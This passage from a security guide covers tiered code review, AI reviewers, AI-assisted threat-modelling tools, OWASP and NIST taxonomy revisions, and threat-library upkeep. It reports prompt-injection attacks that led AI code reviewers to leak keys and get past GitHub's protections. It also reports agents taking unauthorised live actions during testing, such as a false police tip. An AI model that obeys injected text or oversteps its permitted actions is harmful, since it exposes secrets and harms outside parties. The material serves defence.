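Suppose the firm has 20 developers. At the early-2025 rate in the study, they would produce about 100 changes a week. Reviewing each for 20 minutes would take 33 hours. If output grows to 2.09 times that rate, reviewing 209 changes would take 70 hours, and the extra time is nearly a full-time job. With only the original 33 hours, reviewers would have less than ten minutes per change.

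Even 70 hours may be too low, because the median pull request at the company grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. If reading time grew in proportion, the firm would need about 121 hours.

Tiering saves time by spending less of it where a mistake would do little harm. The split here is invented.

| Tier | What the change touches | Changes a week | Review | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Customer data, permissions, logins, outside connections, uploaded files, packages, security tests, build settings, the assistant's rules | 30 | 40 minutes by someone with security training | 20 |
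| Ordinary | Other product code | 80 | 20 minutes | 27 |
| Low | Help text, styling, internal documentation | 99 | 20 minutes each for 10 chosen at random | 3 |

The total is 50 hours, which saves 20 hours but is still 50% more than before. The saving depends on nearly half of the changes being low-tier, which is probably optimistic because features and bug fixes grew faster than routine work at the company.

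In exchange, the firm accepts that nobody reads 89 changes a week, or about 4,600 a year. It does read a random sample of 520 low-tier changes a year. If it finds no security flaw in the sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of low-tier changes with a flaw is 3 ÷ 520, or about 0.6%. As many as 27 of the unread changes could therefore contain a flaw each year, assuming the readers catch every flaw in the sample. The managing director should see that number before accepting the residual risk.

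A dangerous change wrongly placed in the low tier is a bigger worry than a mistake in the help text. If this happened every week, the sample would take about ten weeks on average to include one such change. Software should therefore assign each change the tier of the highest-tier file it touches. Unlisted files count as high-tier until someone classifies them. Neither the developer nor the assistant can lower a tier. Dashboard templates belong in the high tier, even though they look like styling, because they control which data a customer sees.

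The author's familiarity with the code matters too. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people made with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The firm can apply more scrutiny instead by moving a change up one tier when its author has never worked on that part of the system.

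The approval record needs more than a name. Half of the pull requests at the company had a human approval with no comment, and a later investigator couldn't tell whether the approver had read the code. For each change, the firm stores:

- the files it touched and the tier that the software assigned
- the assistant, its model version and the version of the rules
- the results of steps 2 to 5, with the name of anyone who overrode a failure
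- the reviewer and the time of approval, or a note that nobody read it
- for the high tier, a sentence on what the reviewer checked

The last item takes a minute to write. A note such as "Confirmed that the query still filters by customer" is easy to check later, while "looks good" would suggest to the head of development that the review was too quick.

### AI reviewers

The company used AI to fill most of its review gap, and the firm could do the same for its 89 unread changes, but AI review is largely unproven. Researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated reviewers, according to He and colleagues. Wu and colleagues avoided using a model to judge security in their benchmark, partly because such judges can be fooled.

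The firm can use its own code to test a reviewer. The security lead takes 50 past changes, adds a known flaw to each, and mixes them with 200 clean ones. The flaws should come from the threat library and include some missing permission checks. If the reviewer finds 30 of the 50 flaws and raises a false alarm on 40 of the clean changes, its detection rate is 60% and its false alarm rate is 20%. With only 50 flaws in the test, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 72%. At 209 changes a week, a 20% false alarm rate means about 42 false alarms, which would take 3.5 hours to check at five minutes each.

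That trade-off might be worthwhile in the low tier, where nobody would otherwise read the changes, but it would be a bad one in the high tier if people began to skim changes that the AI had passed.

The reviewer may also share weaknesses with the model that wrote the code. The benchmark results offer rough evidence of this. If the six models' failures had been independent, all six would have failed about 24% of the tasks, but all six failed 56%. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on about 25% of all tasks but on only about 15% of those that Claude Fable 5 had failed, so a second model is less useful on the tasks where the firm most needs it.

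An AI reviewer still adds something. On 44% of tasks, at least one of the six models succeeded, compared with 25% for the best model alone, so the firm should choose a reviewer from a different supplier than its coding assistant. These figures also come from writing code, and reviewing it may be easier. Scores jumped after a one-sentence reminder, which suggests that models can avoid many flaws they would otherwise leave in, and the firm can include that reminder in every review.

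An AI reviewer can also be attacked, because it reads text written by whoever proposes the change. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that Aonan Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University got three AI agents to reveal keys. One was Anthropic's security reviewer, which posted its keys as "findings" in a public comment. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10. Guan also got past all three layers of protection on GitHub's agent, including a secret scanner.

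Elad Meged of Novee Security later tested agents from three vendors on the vendors' own projects. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he attributes the flaws to the software around the model. One part approved a command because it looked safe, another published the output by default, and together they leaked a secret. Anthropic fixed each problem he reported, and he then found another route.

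Microsoft (2026) advises treating an AI workflow as high-risk if it reads untrusted content from GitHub and also has access to secrets, file-reading tools or a way to communicate externally. The firm's projects are private, so strangers can't propose changes. But untrusted text could still enter a project if a developer pasted in a customer's bug report or added a new package, which contains text from outside the firm.

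The firm therefore runs the AI reviewer in an isolated environment with no passwords or keys and no internet access except to the model supplier. The reviewer can read the proposed change, add comments that only staff can see, and move the change up a tier. It can't move a change down a tier or approve anything. The company in the study had begun to let some changes through on AI review and automatic approval, so text that fooled the reviewer could put code into the product. At the firm, such text could at most suppress a warning, and the change would still have to pass steps 2 to 5 and any human review its tier requires.

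## Using the library across many teams: Auspex, Adobe and TUI

The email-to-report firm has one system, and its staff can discuss every entry together. Suppose the retailer has grown to 60 product teams that are adding AI to their software, with only three security specialists. SAFECode's *Threat Modeling at Scale* (2023) lists what makes threat modelling hard in such a company, including scattered developers, frequent releases and many teams working on different components. If every team needs one review a month and each review takes a specialist eight hours, reviews would take 480 hours a month, which is all the working time of the three specialists.

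Box's *Big Cybersecurity Bet #4* says that the number of design reviews can grow only as fast as the security team, while development keeps speeding up. Twilio's *Beyond the checklist* compares security review to a waiting room and attributes the wait to the number of teams with new ideas rather than to any failure by the reviewers. The older remedy is to train one developer in each team. Several companies now have a language model draft the threat model and people correct it.

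### Auspex at JPMorgan Chase

In *Auspex*, Crossman, Plummer and colleagues (2025) describe an assistant they built at the bank JPMorgan Chase. The user uploads an architecture diagram or a written description of a system. A series of prompts to a language model then produces a full description, a shorter one, a list of the features that matter most for security, and a list of components to examine. The user can correct each result along the way.

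Next, the user picks a role for the model, such as cloud security analyst. One prompt generates threat scenarios, and others match each scenario to STRIDE categories, the property at stake (confidentiality, integrity or availability), ATT&CK techniques and possible mitigations.

Crossman and colleagues gathered the policies and procedures of the bank's threat modellers, along with the modellers' accounts of their daily work, and wrote them into the prompts. They call this tradecraft prompting. They withheld the full prompts as proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the work.

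For the evaluation, eight experts each judged Auspex's output for one real banking system they had already modelled by hand. Auspex worked from diagrams using GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old, and produced 246 threats. The experts marked a threat as a false positive if it wasn't an actual threat or wasn't possible.

| Experts' judgement | Threats | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic and not a false positive | 126 | 51% |
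| Not a false positive, but neutral or doubtful about its realism | 35 | 14% |
| False positive | 85 | 35% |

The experts also called 16 of the 85 false positives realistic. They may have meant that the threat was plausible in general but impossible in that system.

Nobody knows how many threats Auspex missed. Crossman and colleagues didn't measure its output against the experts' own threat models, the obvious comparison, because they found the experts' methods too varied. The evaluation also had no comparison group working manually or with another tool, so it doesn't test the claim that Auspex takes minutes to do what takes weeks or months by hand.

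The experts could also correct the STRIDE categories, and seven of the eight made no changes. Crossman and colleagues take this to mean that the categories needed none, but the result would be the same if the experts had stopped checking. An expert who has just marked a threat as impossible has little reason to correct its category.

All eight judges were specialists who already knew the system, which is the bigger problem for the retailer. A product team without a specialist might not have recognised those 85 false positives.

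### Adobe and TUI

Adobe gives its tool directly to product teams. According to Adobe's *Scaling your threat modeling program using GenAI*, a team supplies design documents, and the tool identifies threats, suggests remedies and links each threat to public lists of software weaknesses (CWE) and attack patterns (CAPEC). Adobe built its security policies and best-practice documents into the tool. For critical reviews, a security researcher works with the team and does some threat modelling by hand. Teams decide how often to update their threat models.

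TUI, a travel group, built its threat modeling system on Amazon Bedrock, which supplies language models, and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which runs agents. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reports in *How TUI scales threat modeling for 100+ teams with Amazon Bedrock* (2026) that the system serves more than 100 product teams and applies TUI's security standards consistently. Shostack found many of the system's design decisions interesting.

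Companies that don't want to build their own system can buy one. In June, AWS (2026) released a preview of threat modelling in its Security Agent, which developers can use from their code editors. According to AWS documentation, it accepts design documents, source code or both, and gives each threat a severity, a STRIDE category and recommendations. Help Net Security's *ThreatModeler introduces Nexus to automate threat modeling with AI governance* (2026) describes a rival product and a customer that halved its effort.

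The companies themselves reported all the results in this table.

| Company | Reported result | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | More than 400 "actionable" threats found | Adobe doesn't give the number of systems, false alarms or missed threats |
| Adobe | 80% of threat models created in under 30 minutes | Adobe gives no earlier figure, and a fast model can be a bad one |
| Adobe | 160% increase in productivity and efficiency | Adobe doesn't explain what it measured |
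| TUI | Threat modelling time cut by up to 70% | "Up to" describes the best case, so the typical saving may be much smaller |
| ThreatModeler | 50% less effort | The figure comes from one unnamed financial firm |

Adobe reports no comparison group. Its 400 threats may include many that the teams would have found anyway.

### From a design document to a ticket

A company can connect its existing threat library to such a tool. Suppose the retailer's returns team is planning an assistant that reads customers' messages and photos of damaged goods, looks up the order and issues refunds of up to £50.

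The tool starts by extracting components, data flows and trust boundaries from the design document and diagram. The team then corrects this list, because the tool won't identify threats to a component that isn't on it. TechTarget's *How to operationalize threat modeling with AI* warns that where documentation is poor, threat modellers tend to miss data flows, outside dependencies and trust boundaries. Source code can fill some of these gaps. If the code sends photos to an outside recognition service that isn't in the document, the tool can flag this to the team.

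Dropzone AI's *Scaling Threat Modeling with AI Copilots*, a vendor's account of one team's trial, reports that incomplete diagrams led to poor reasoning, and that converting complex diagrams into structured text improved the results but took more preparation.

Ordinary software next retrieves matching entries from the threat library. Each entry has tags such as "reads text from outsiders", "can open customer records" and "can move money". The returns assistant fits all three, so the search finds the entry that the retailer wrote for its support chatbot about hidden instructions in customers' emails. A second search, by similarity of meaning, can add entries that the tags missed. Both searches should err towards returning too many entries, because the team can reject irrelevant ones but can't notice those that are missing.

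The model then drafts a version of each entry for the new system. Here it might write that a customer could hide an instruction in a photo and get a refund on another customer's order. The draft has to cite the library entry and the components involved, and say "unknown" where the documents don't show whether a precondition is met. Software can check that the cited entry and components exist, which is an easy way to catch some invented threats.

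Software also attaches the playbook by following the link in the library, so the model can't make up a control. The team still has to check that the playbook fits. Limiting the account to the customer's own orders works for both assistants, but the support chatbot's playbook won't include a cap on refunds.

A named person in the returns team accepts or rejects each draft and gives a reason for every rejection:

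- The component doesn't exist.
- The threat duplicates another one.
- The threat is impossible in this system.
- A control already prevents it, with a link to a passing test.

A decision to live with a real threat needs a signature from whoever can accept the residual risk. AWS describes an approval workflow that TUI uses for exceptions to its security policies, and the retailer could use a similar one. A specialist checks every rejection of a high-impact threat and a random sample of the others.

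Each accepted threat becomes a ticket in the system the developers already use, as developers at the email-to-report firm had asked. The ticket contains the entry number, the playbook, an owner, a due date and the test that must pass before anyone can close it.

Sometimes many teams get the same ticket. If twelve applications can all read every customer's orders, the fault is probably in how the order system grants access, and the team that runs it should get one ticket instead of twelve teams getting one each. Adobe keeps all its threat models in a central repository partly to find recurring problems like this. A repository like this would also be very useful to an attacker, so the retailer should let each team see only its own models.

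Teams have to repeat the process when the design changes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes TITO, a tool that sorts threats by MAESTRO category and can run as part of the software build. TITO's developers wanted an alternative to documents that are out of date as soon as they are written.

Running it only at build time would be late for the returns assistant, because the team has already written the refund function by then. In a survey of 250 respondents quoted by Help Net Security, threat modelling of AI-generated code happened before coding 31% of the time, during coding 45% of the time, and afterwards 24% of the time.

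### Retrieving entries or inventing threats

Without a library, a model can still produce a fluent list of threats to the returns assistant within seconds, but nobody at the retailer has reviewed those threats, and they aren't linked to tests or playbooks. Two teams with the same design may also get different lists. If the model retrieves threats from the library instead, a specialist can improve one entry and then find every team that uses it.

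Retrieval can't find a threat the library doesn't contain. It also depends on the diagram, which is why ThreatFinderAI missed the email-to-report system's supply chain.

There is little measured evidence on which approach is more accurate. Auspex is close to free generation, because the model composes the threats itself, although its prompts contain expert methods and glossaries. About 65% of its threats passed the experts' check for false positives. In the trial described by Dropzone AI, retrieval worked far better than very large prompts, especially as the knowledge base grew, but the tool hadn't consistently reached about 70% accuracy, the level at which Dropzone AI would treat it as more than a supplement. The two figures come from different systems, models and definitions of accuracy, so they don't show which approach is more accurate.

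There is even less evidence for other tools. PILLAR, a privacy tool, can give a model a set of possible threats and ask it whether each one applies and why. That is close to what the retailer needs, but Crossman and colleagues found no formal evaluation of it. ThreatModeler says that its AI agents draw on more than 1,500 catalogued threats and a fixed framework, and its product chief argues that customers need more than "another prompt". He has a commercial interest in that argument, but it is consistent with the trial's result.

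The retailer can use both methods if it keeps their results separate. The tool first retrieves entries from the library, then prompts the model for threats that the library doesn't cover and puts those in a second list marked as unreviewed. When a specialist accepts a threat from that list, it becomes a library entry that every team can use.

The retailer can also measure the difference itself. It could take ten older systems that outside testers have already examined, run each method on their original design documents, and count how many of the testers' findings each list includes. It could also count the false threats in each list, so that a method doesn't score better just by listing more threats.

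### Noise, and engineers who stop thinking

Generated threat models can contain many false positives. At Auspex's rates, the retailer's 60 systems would produce about 1,850 threats, about 640 of them false. Reading all 1,850 at five minutes each would take 154 hours, much less than the specialists' 480 hours, but developers would have to be able to tell the false threats from the real ones.

People also stop reading carefully when there is too much to read. According to Thoughtworks' *Securing AI-native systems beyond human-in-the-loop controls*, a reviewer who checks 10 outputs a day can push back, but one who faces 100,000 approves whatever arrives. Shostack opened his November 2026 roundup by recommending Kristen Maevyn's essay *The Decoherence Trap*, about low-quality AI output drowning out useful information.

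The other worry is that engineers will learn less. People learn a good deal about their system while arguing over a diagram of it. A team that receives a finished diagram and list of threats may never have that argument, and may be no better at spotting the next problem. Neither Adobe nor the Auspex researchers measured whether this happens.

Adobe replies that manual threat modelling couldn't keep up with its products and left gaps in security. This argument is strong if most teams would otherwise have no threat model at all, but much weaker for a team that used to hold a good workshop and now skips it. Adobe also says it requires a researcher to take part in critical reviews to prevent over-reliance on AI.

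Vendors tend to blame the noise on missing information. In Help Net Security's *Apiiro introduces AI Threat Modeling to identify risks before code exists* (2026), Apiiro argues that tools that can't read the code flag threats that existing controls already handle, and can't confirm that anyone carried out a fix. Apiiro has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells a tool that reads the code, but the explanation is plausible and would account for some of the Auspex threats that experts called both realistic and false.

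Thoughtworks would let AI draft the diagram, the threats and a risk register, and have experts review them. The retailer has too few experts to review everything, so the experts should concentrate on high-impact threats.

Training may help with the worry about engineers' thinking. *Threat Modeling Intensive with Complete AI* (Yun, 2026) describes a four-day course in which students learn the fundamentals, including how to draw data flow diagrams, before they use AI. Yun is a software engineer at Shostack's company, which sells the course.

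The retailer can use the same order in everyday work, with each team writing its own list of threats before the tool shows one. Comparing the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many threats both missed. Suppose the team lists 12 real threats and the tool lists 20, with 8 on both lists. The tool found two-thirds of the team's threats (8 ÷ 12). If it also found two-thirds of all threats, there are 30 in total (20 ÷ ⅔). The two lists together contain 24, so about six are on neither list.

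Biologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that the two lists are independent, but both are more likely to include obvious threats, so the true number missed is probably higher than six. If a team's own lists keep getting shorter over time while its systems don't get any simpler, its engineers may be relying on the tool instead of thinking for themselves.

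### Measuring use

Adobe's count of 400 threats measures volume, and a tool could double such a count by wording every threat in two ways. At an Amazon conference covered in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, the company's security leaders recommended measuring how quickly teams fix problems instead of how many they find. TechTarget advises collecting baseline figures at the start.

The retailer could use four measures, though a team under pressure to look good can distort any of them.

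| Measure | How a team could game it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of entries with a passing test | Delete difficult entries or write tests that can't fail | Report deletions; confirm that each test fails when someone turns the control off |
| Time from finding to fix | Record findings late, close tickets early, or fix only the easy ones | Start the clock when the tool drafts the threat; include open tickets |
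| Share of suggestions rejected, by reason | Accept everything unread, or reject real threats to avoid work | Add a known false threat to some batches; have a specialist sample the rejections |
| Threats found later, in incidents or outside tests | Classify incidents as something else, or keep vague entries that match anything | Have someone outside the team compare each incident with the library as it stood the day before |

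A team can easily raise its score without making anything safer by deleting untested entries. If it has 12 passing tests for 20 entries, it scores 60%. Deleting five of the untested entries raises the score to 80% (12 ÷ 15).

Average repair times can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a team fixes eight small problems in two days each and leaves two serious ones open for 200 days. The average is two days for closed tickets alone, but about 42 days if the open tickets are counted at their current age ((8 × 2 + 2 × 200) ÷ 10). The median is two days with or without the open tickets, so the retailer should also report the age of the oldest open ticket for a high-impact threat.

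The rejection rate shouldn't have a target, because both extremes can be bad. If the tool is about as accurate as Auspex was, a team that rejects nothing probably isn't reading the output. A team that rejects 90% may have a poor diagram, an unusual system or too much work. The reasons given for rejections help to identify the cause. Many rejections for missing components suggest a fault in the first step, while many for existing controls suggest that the tool lacks information about what the team has already built.

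Threats that turn up later are the most informative measure, although there may be only a few a year. Findings from outside testers add to the number. For each one, the retailer should establish what had gone wrong:

- If the library had no entry for the threat, a specialist writes one and searches for other teams that need it.
- If the search didn't return the entry, someone corrects its tags.
- If the team rejected the threat, the specialist looks at the reason and at similar rejections elsewhere.
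- If the team accepted the threat and the control failed, the owner repairs the playbook and its test.

An entry counts as a match only if it names the same component and consequence as the incident. Otherwise the retailer could use an entry such as "prompt injection may cause harm" to claim that it had foreseen almost everything.

With 60 teams, the retailer can also create the comparison group that Adobe's figures lack. It could randomly choose 30 teams to start using the tool and have the other 30 work as before for six months. Outside testers would then examine systems from both groups without knowing which teams had used the tool. The testers would decide what counted as a flaw, so neither group could easily manipulate the result.

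## Keeping the library current: the 2026 revisions and agent incidents

A threat library can go out of date even if the software it describes doesn't change. Suppose the retailer wrote the entries for its support chatbot in spring 2026, using the 2025 edition of the OWASP list. When OWASP published its next edition in August, it assigned most of the numbers used in those entries to different risks.

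### What OWASP changed

The 2026 edition keeps all ten categories but reorders eight of them, as Real Python notes. The scope changes in this table come mainly from Invicti's comparison of the two editions.

| Risk | 2025 | 2026 | Change in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Adds instructions hidden in images, audio or video |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | None reported |
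| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Refers readers to the agentic list when the model acts for itself |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Adds misplaced trust in model files and similar components |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Adds tampering through fine-tuning |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Stresses requests that are cheap to send and expensive to answer |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Adds wrong output that triggers actions in other software |
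| System prompt leakage, now hidden context exposure | 7 | 8 | Covers everything the model sees and the user doesn't |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | None |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Adds terminals, and programs that load outside images automatically |

Invicti calls excessive agency's rise of three places the biggest on the list, but unbounded consumption rose four.

A script that only replaces the old numbers with the new ones would miss most of these changes. Vector and embedding weaknesses is the only category that moved without a change in scope. The change to prompt injection is the easiest to overlook because its number stayed the same. The retailer's planned returns assistant reads customers' photos, so its prompt injection tests now need images as well as text.

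### Three entries migrated by hand

The retailer's three entries here are invented, like the details of its systems.

| Entry | Threat | Old source | New source | Relation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC-04 | A reply reveals another customer's order because the chatbot's account can open every record | LLM06:2025 | LLM03:2026 | Roughly equal | Keep the text; check the agentic list |
| SC-09 | A reply contains a script that runs on the screen where staff check replies | LLM05:2025 | LLM10:2026 | New category is broader | Keep the text; add two entries |
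| SC-11 | A customer gets the chatbot to reveal its instructions | LLM07:2025 | LLM08:2026 | New category is broader | Rewrite; reconsider the accepted risk |

SC-04 needs little work beyond a search of the agentic list for a matching risk. The higher ranking doesn't change the entry's score, because the chatbot's access hasn't changed since July. If the ticket to restrict the account is still open, the release of the new edition is a good time for the owner to ask why.

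For SC-09, the broader category leads the team to identify two problems with the retailer's own software. The staff screen displays the chatbot's replies and also loads outside images, which is how the data was leaked in EchoLeak. The engineers read the chatbot's logs in a terminal, a text window that obeys control codes hidden in the text. Different people would fix these problems, so the team leaves SC-09 as it is and writes SC-17 for the images and SC-18 for the terminal.

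SC-11 changes the most. In the spring, the head of customer-service systems accepted the risk because the instructions contained only opening hours and advice on tone. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) lists other things that hidden context may now include, such as user roles, internal settings and the descriptions that tell a model how to call its tools. The team therefore prints and reads one complete prompt, exactly as the software sends it. They find an access key for the order system in a tool description. They also find that the rule requiring approval for refunds above £50 appears only in the instructions to the model.

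SC Media reports that OWASP advises assuming outsiders could discover hidden context, keeping credentials out of it, and never using it as the only control over who may do what. The retailer replaces the key and stores the new one in the software that makes the call. The order system now enforces the refund limit instead of the model. The owner's earlier acceptance no longer applies because it covered a much smaller risk.

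### Identifiers, versions and mappings

SC-09 keeps its own number during the migration, so the tickets, tests and playbook that cite it still refer to the right threat. If the retailer had called the entry "LLM05", an old test result for harmful scripts would now look like a result for data poisoning. An organisation should use each of its own identifiers for only one threat, and should not reuse the identifier after retiring the entry.

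The source field should record the edition, the identifier, the title and the day the team copied them, because an edition's year can mislead. OWASP dated the 2025 edition 17 November 2024 (OWASP, 2024) and its successor 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026), so the 2025 edition was still the correct one to cite in July 2026. The team should also keep a copy of the document itself.

The organisation should also copy identifiers from OWASP's document rather than from news coverage, because news reports disagree on the numbering. For the 2026 edition, Cyber Security News lists misinformation as LLM08 and unbounded consumption as LLM10, while Invicti and SC Media put misinformation seventh and unbounded consumption sixth.

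Links can also disappear between editions. According to Invicti, each risk in the 2025 edition had its own links to other frameworks, and OWASP has replaced them with a single appendix. If a library entry stored "see the links under LLM05" instead of an ATLAS number, its maintainers would have to find the match again.

The mapping record is the table above, with a name and date added to each row. The team adds rows and never overwrites them, so an auditor reading a test report from June 2026 can see what its labels meant at the time. The relation column also needs the value "none" for older entries that have lost their OWASP category. The 2025 edition dropped model theft, according to Real Python, but a company that hosts its own model could still have it stolen.

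Each additional source adds to this work. The *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps OWASP's risks to controls in 25 frameworks. If each framework changed once every two years, a library tied directly to all 25 would need a migration about once a month. The retailer can link its entries to two or three sources and use OWASP's crosswalk when an auditor asks about another framework.

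### Why a lower rank is no reason to drop a control

A risk can fall in the ranking without becoming less common, so output handling's drop from fifth to tenth is no reason to stop cleaning the chatbot's replies. For example, if output handling caused 50 incidents in each of two years while the five risks below it rose from 40 incidents each to 60, it would fall from fifth to tenth. Invicti attributes the actual drop to other risks rising, and the output handling category now covers more than it did before.

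The control may also be why there are so few incidents, and it may protect against more than one threat. For example, removing external images from replies also helps prevent sensitive information disclosure, which is still second on the list.

The retailer needs evidence from its own system before it drops a control. The team can switch the control off in a test copy and run the tests for every entry that depends on it. If every test still passes, the team has to find out whether another control does the same job or the tests are too weak.

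### NIST's draft taxonomy

On 9 November 2026 NIST published a draft of its next taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, SP 2400-102 E2026, by Hamin and four co-authors. Comments are due by 18 December. The draft builds on the earlier NIST AI 100-2 series, whose latest edition appeared in March 2025. Because the series number has changed, a script that searches for a new "AI 100-2" document would miss it.

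The draft also uses new vocabulary. Its abstract refers to "SI systems", short for super intelligence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order directs US agencies to use that term for artificial intelligence in official communications. A program that compares the old and new texts word by word could report hundreds of changes from "AI" to "SI", making the few that matter hard to find. The team should replace one term with the other before running the comparison.

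Other name changes do alter the meaning. In the 2025 edition, NIST renamed its "Abuse" attack class "Misuse". SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* reports that the renamed class also includes jailbreaks and attempts to bypass a model's safety training. Someone has to check whether each entry filed under "Abuse" should now cover those.

A draft may change before it becomes final, or may never become final. NIST (2019) published a draft taxonomy in October and marked it obsolete more than three years later because another draft had replaced it. A team that had relabelled its whole library to match the first draft would have had to relabel it again.

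The retailer should therefore keep its existing labels for now. It can list the entries that the draft would affect, and send NIST a comment before 18 December if a definition would cause trouble. When the final version appears, the team compares it with the draft and migrates the labels once.

The one exception is when the draft describes a threat that the retailer's software already faces. The team should then write an entry immediately, in its own words, with "draft, 9 November 2026" in the source field, because the software faces the threat whether or not NIST has finished editing the document.

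### Agents that exceed their task without an attacker

Events can also make a library out of date. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases in which their own agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. About half of the cases reached an outside party, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and an Australian government health portal. The article is an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, who puts the true number above 80 by his own count.

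A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days. Anthropic mainly blamed its testing arrangements, in which a misunderstanding with a partner had left machines connected to the live internet.

On 16 October three US agencies, including NIST, published ten voluntary practices for such incidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break the operator's limits, without being told to by the operator or an attacker. Prompt injection doesn't count, because an attacker gave the instruction. The agencies also define a near-miss, so an organisation can record cases it stopped in time.

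The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, but a company that only uses agents can have a smaller version of the same problem. The retailer adds this entry for its returns assistant.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Number and title | RA-06: the returns assistant acts on live systems during a test |
| Threat actor | None |
| Preconditions | The test copy can reach live services; its credentials work there; the permitted actions don't complete the task |
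| What happens | The assistant is working through dummy returns, finds a collection it can't book, and uses the live courier service instead |
| Consequence | Couriers visit real customers; the retailer pays for the visits and has to explain them |
| Owner | Head of returns |
| Evidence | Model developers' disclosures about much more capable agents on longer tasks; nobody has tested this assistant |
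| Likelihood and impact | 2 (range 1 to 4) × 3 = 6 (range 3 to 12) |
| Controls | Separate test credentials; a short list of permitted addresses; a spending cap at the courier; a stop switch outside the assistant's reach |
| Test | Ordinary software in the test copy tries a live address and a live login; both must fail |
| Detection | The courier's log shows a request from the test account; someone uses a decoy login planted in the test copy |
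| Response | Stop the assistant; pause others with the same tools; revoke credentials; save the logs; call the courier that day |
| Residual risk | The assistant can still misuse a permitted service; the operations director decides |

ATLAS gives limited help with RA-06 because it groups techniques by attackers' goals, and this entry has no attacker. The closest match on OWASP's main list is excessive agency, since too much access is dangerous whatever makes the model use it. Real Python mentions rogue agents among the risks on OWASP's agentic list, but the team should check whether the definition assumes that someone has tampered with the agent before citing it. For controls, the team can look at the Agent Control Standard, which OWASP (2026) describes as a step towards enforcing limits while an agent runs.

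The agencies' practices are more useful for responding to an incident. They advise operators to expect agents to find misconfigurations often, to place monitoring where the agent cannot access it, and to replay the incident against the repaired controls before restarting. The TechRadar article objects that the monitoring advice omits logins and access tokens, which a deployed agent uses to do its work. It recommends relying on the logs of the systems that receive the agent's requests and treating the agent's own report of what it did as an unverified claim. RA-06 therefore uses the courier's log.

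MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main incident response guide and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

Responders may not know at first whether a hidden instruction caused the agent's behaviour, so the playbooks for RA-06 and prompt injection should begin with the same steps. If an investigator later finds an instruction in a customer's photo, the retailer moves the case to the prompt injection entry.

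### What should trigger a review

If each of the retailer's 60 teams has 20 entries, rereading all 1,200 at ten minutes each would take 200 hours. Each trigger should therefore reopen only the entries it could affect.

| Trigger | Who or what raises it | Entries to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| New model or version | A change to the model name in the software's settings | All entries for that application, after the regression tests |
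| New tool or wider access | The administrator who issues the credential | Entries on excessive agency, prompt injection and RA-06 |
| New data source | The developer who connects it | Entries on untrusted text and on the data it exposes |
| New supplier or contract terms | The purchasing department | Entries on the supply chain and on data sent outside |
| Incident or near-miss, here or elsewhere | The duty analyst, or whoever follows security news | Entries with the same component, access or consequence |
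| New edition of a source | The library's editor | Entries that cite a category whose scope has changed |

Most of these triggers depend on knowing what the company runs. Farmer and Abutouq's *Cyber AI Profiles* reports that a NIST draft urges organisations to inventory their models, agents, keys, datasets and permissions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes similar advice from a NIST workshop, which added suppliers to the list. If the returns assistant isn't in the inventory, nobody will reopen its entries when its supplier changes the model. Every entry also has a fixed review date, in case a trigger fails.

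### Retiring an entry

The team also has to remove entries from the library, or people will stop reading it. Suppose the retailer stops using the outside service that recognises damaged goods in photos. Entry RA-03 covers a leak of customers' photos from that service. The team can't retire the entry on the day the service is switched off, because the supplier still holds the photos.

The retailer follows the same procedure each time:

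1. The owner states why the threat can no longer occur. Acceptable reasons are that the component has gone or that another entry now covers the threat. A year without incidents is not enough, and neither is a lower public ranking.
2. Someone outside the team checks the evidence. For RA-03, this means the supplier's written confirmation that it has deleted the photos, and proof that the old access key no longer works.
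3. The team looks up each control in the matrix of threats and controls. It keeps any control that another entry needs, along with that control's tests.
4. The owner marks the entry "retired" with the date, the reason, the replacement if there is one, and the change that would bring it back.
5. The library's editor removes the entry from searches for new threat models but keeps the full text, the test results and the number.

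NIST's page for the 2019 draft is a good model for step 4. The draft is still online, with a dated note at the top that names its replacement. If the retailer sends photos to an outside service again, the new team can start from RA-03 and its old tests.
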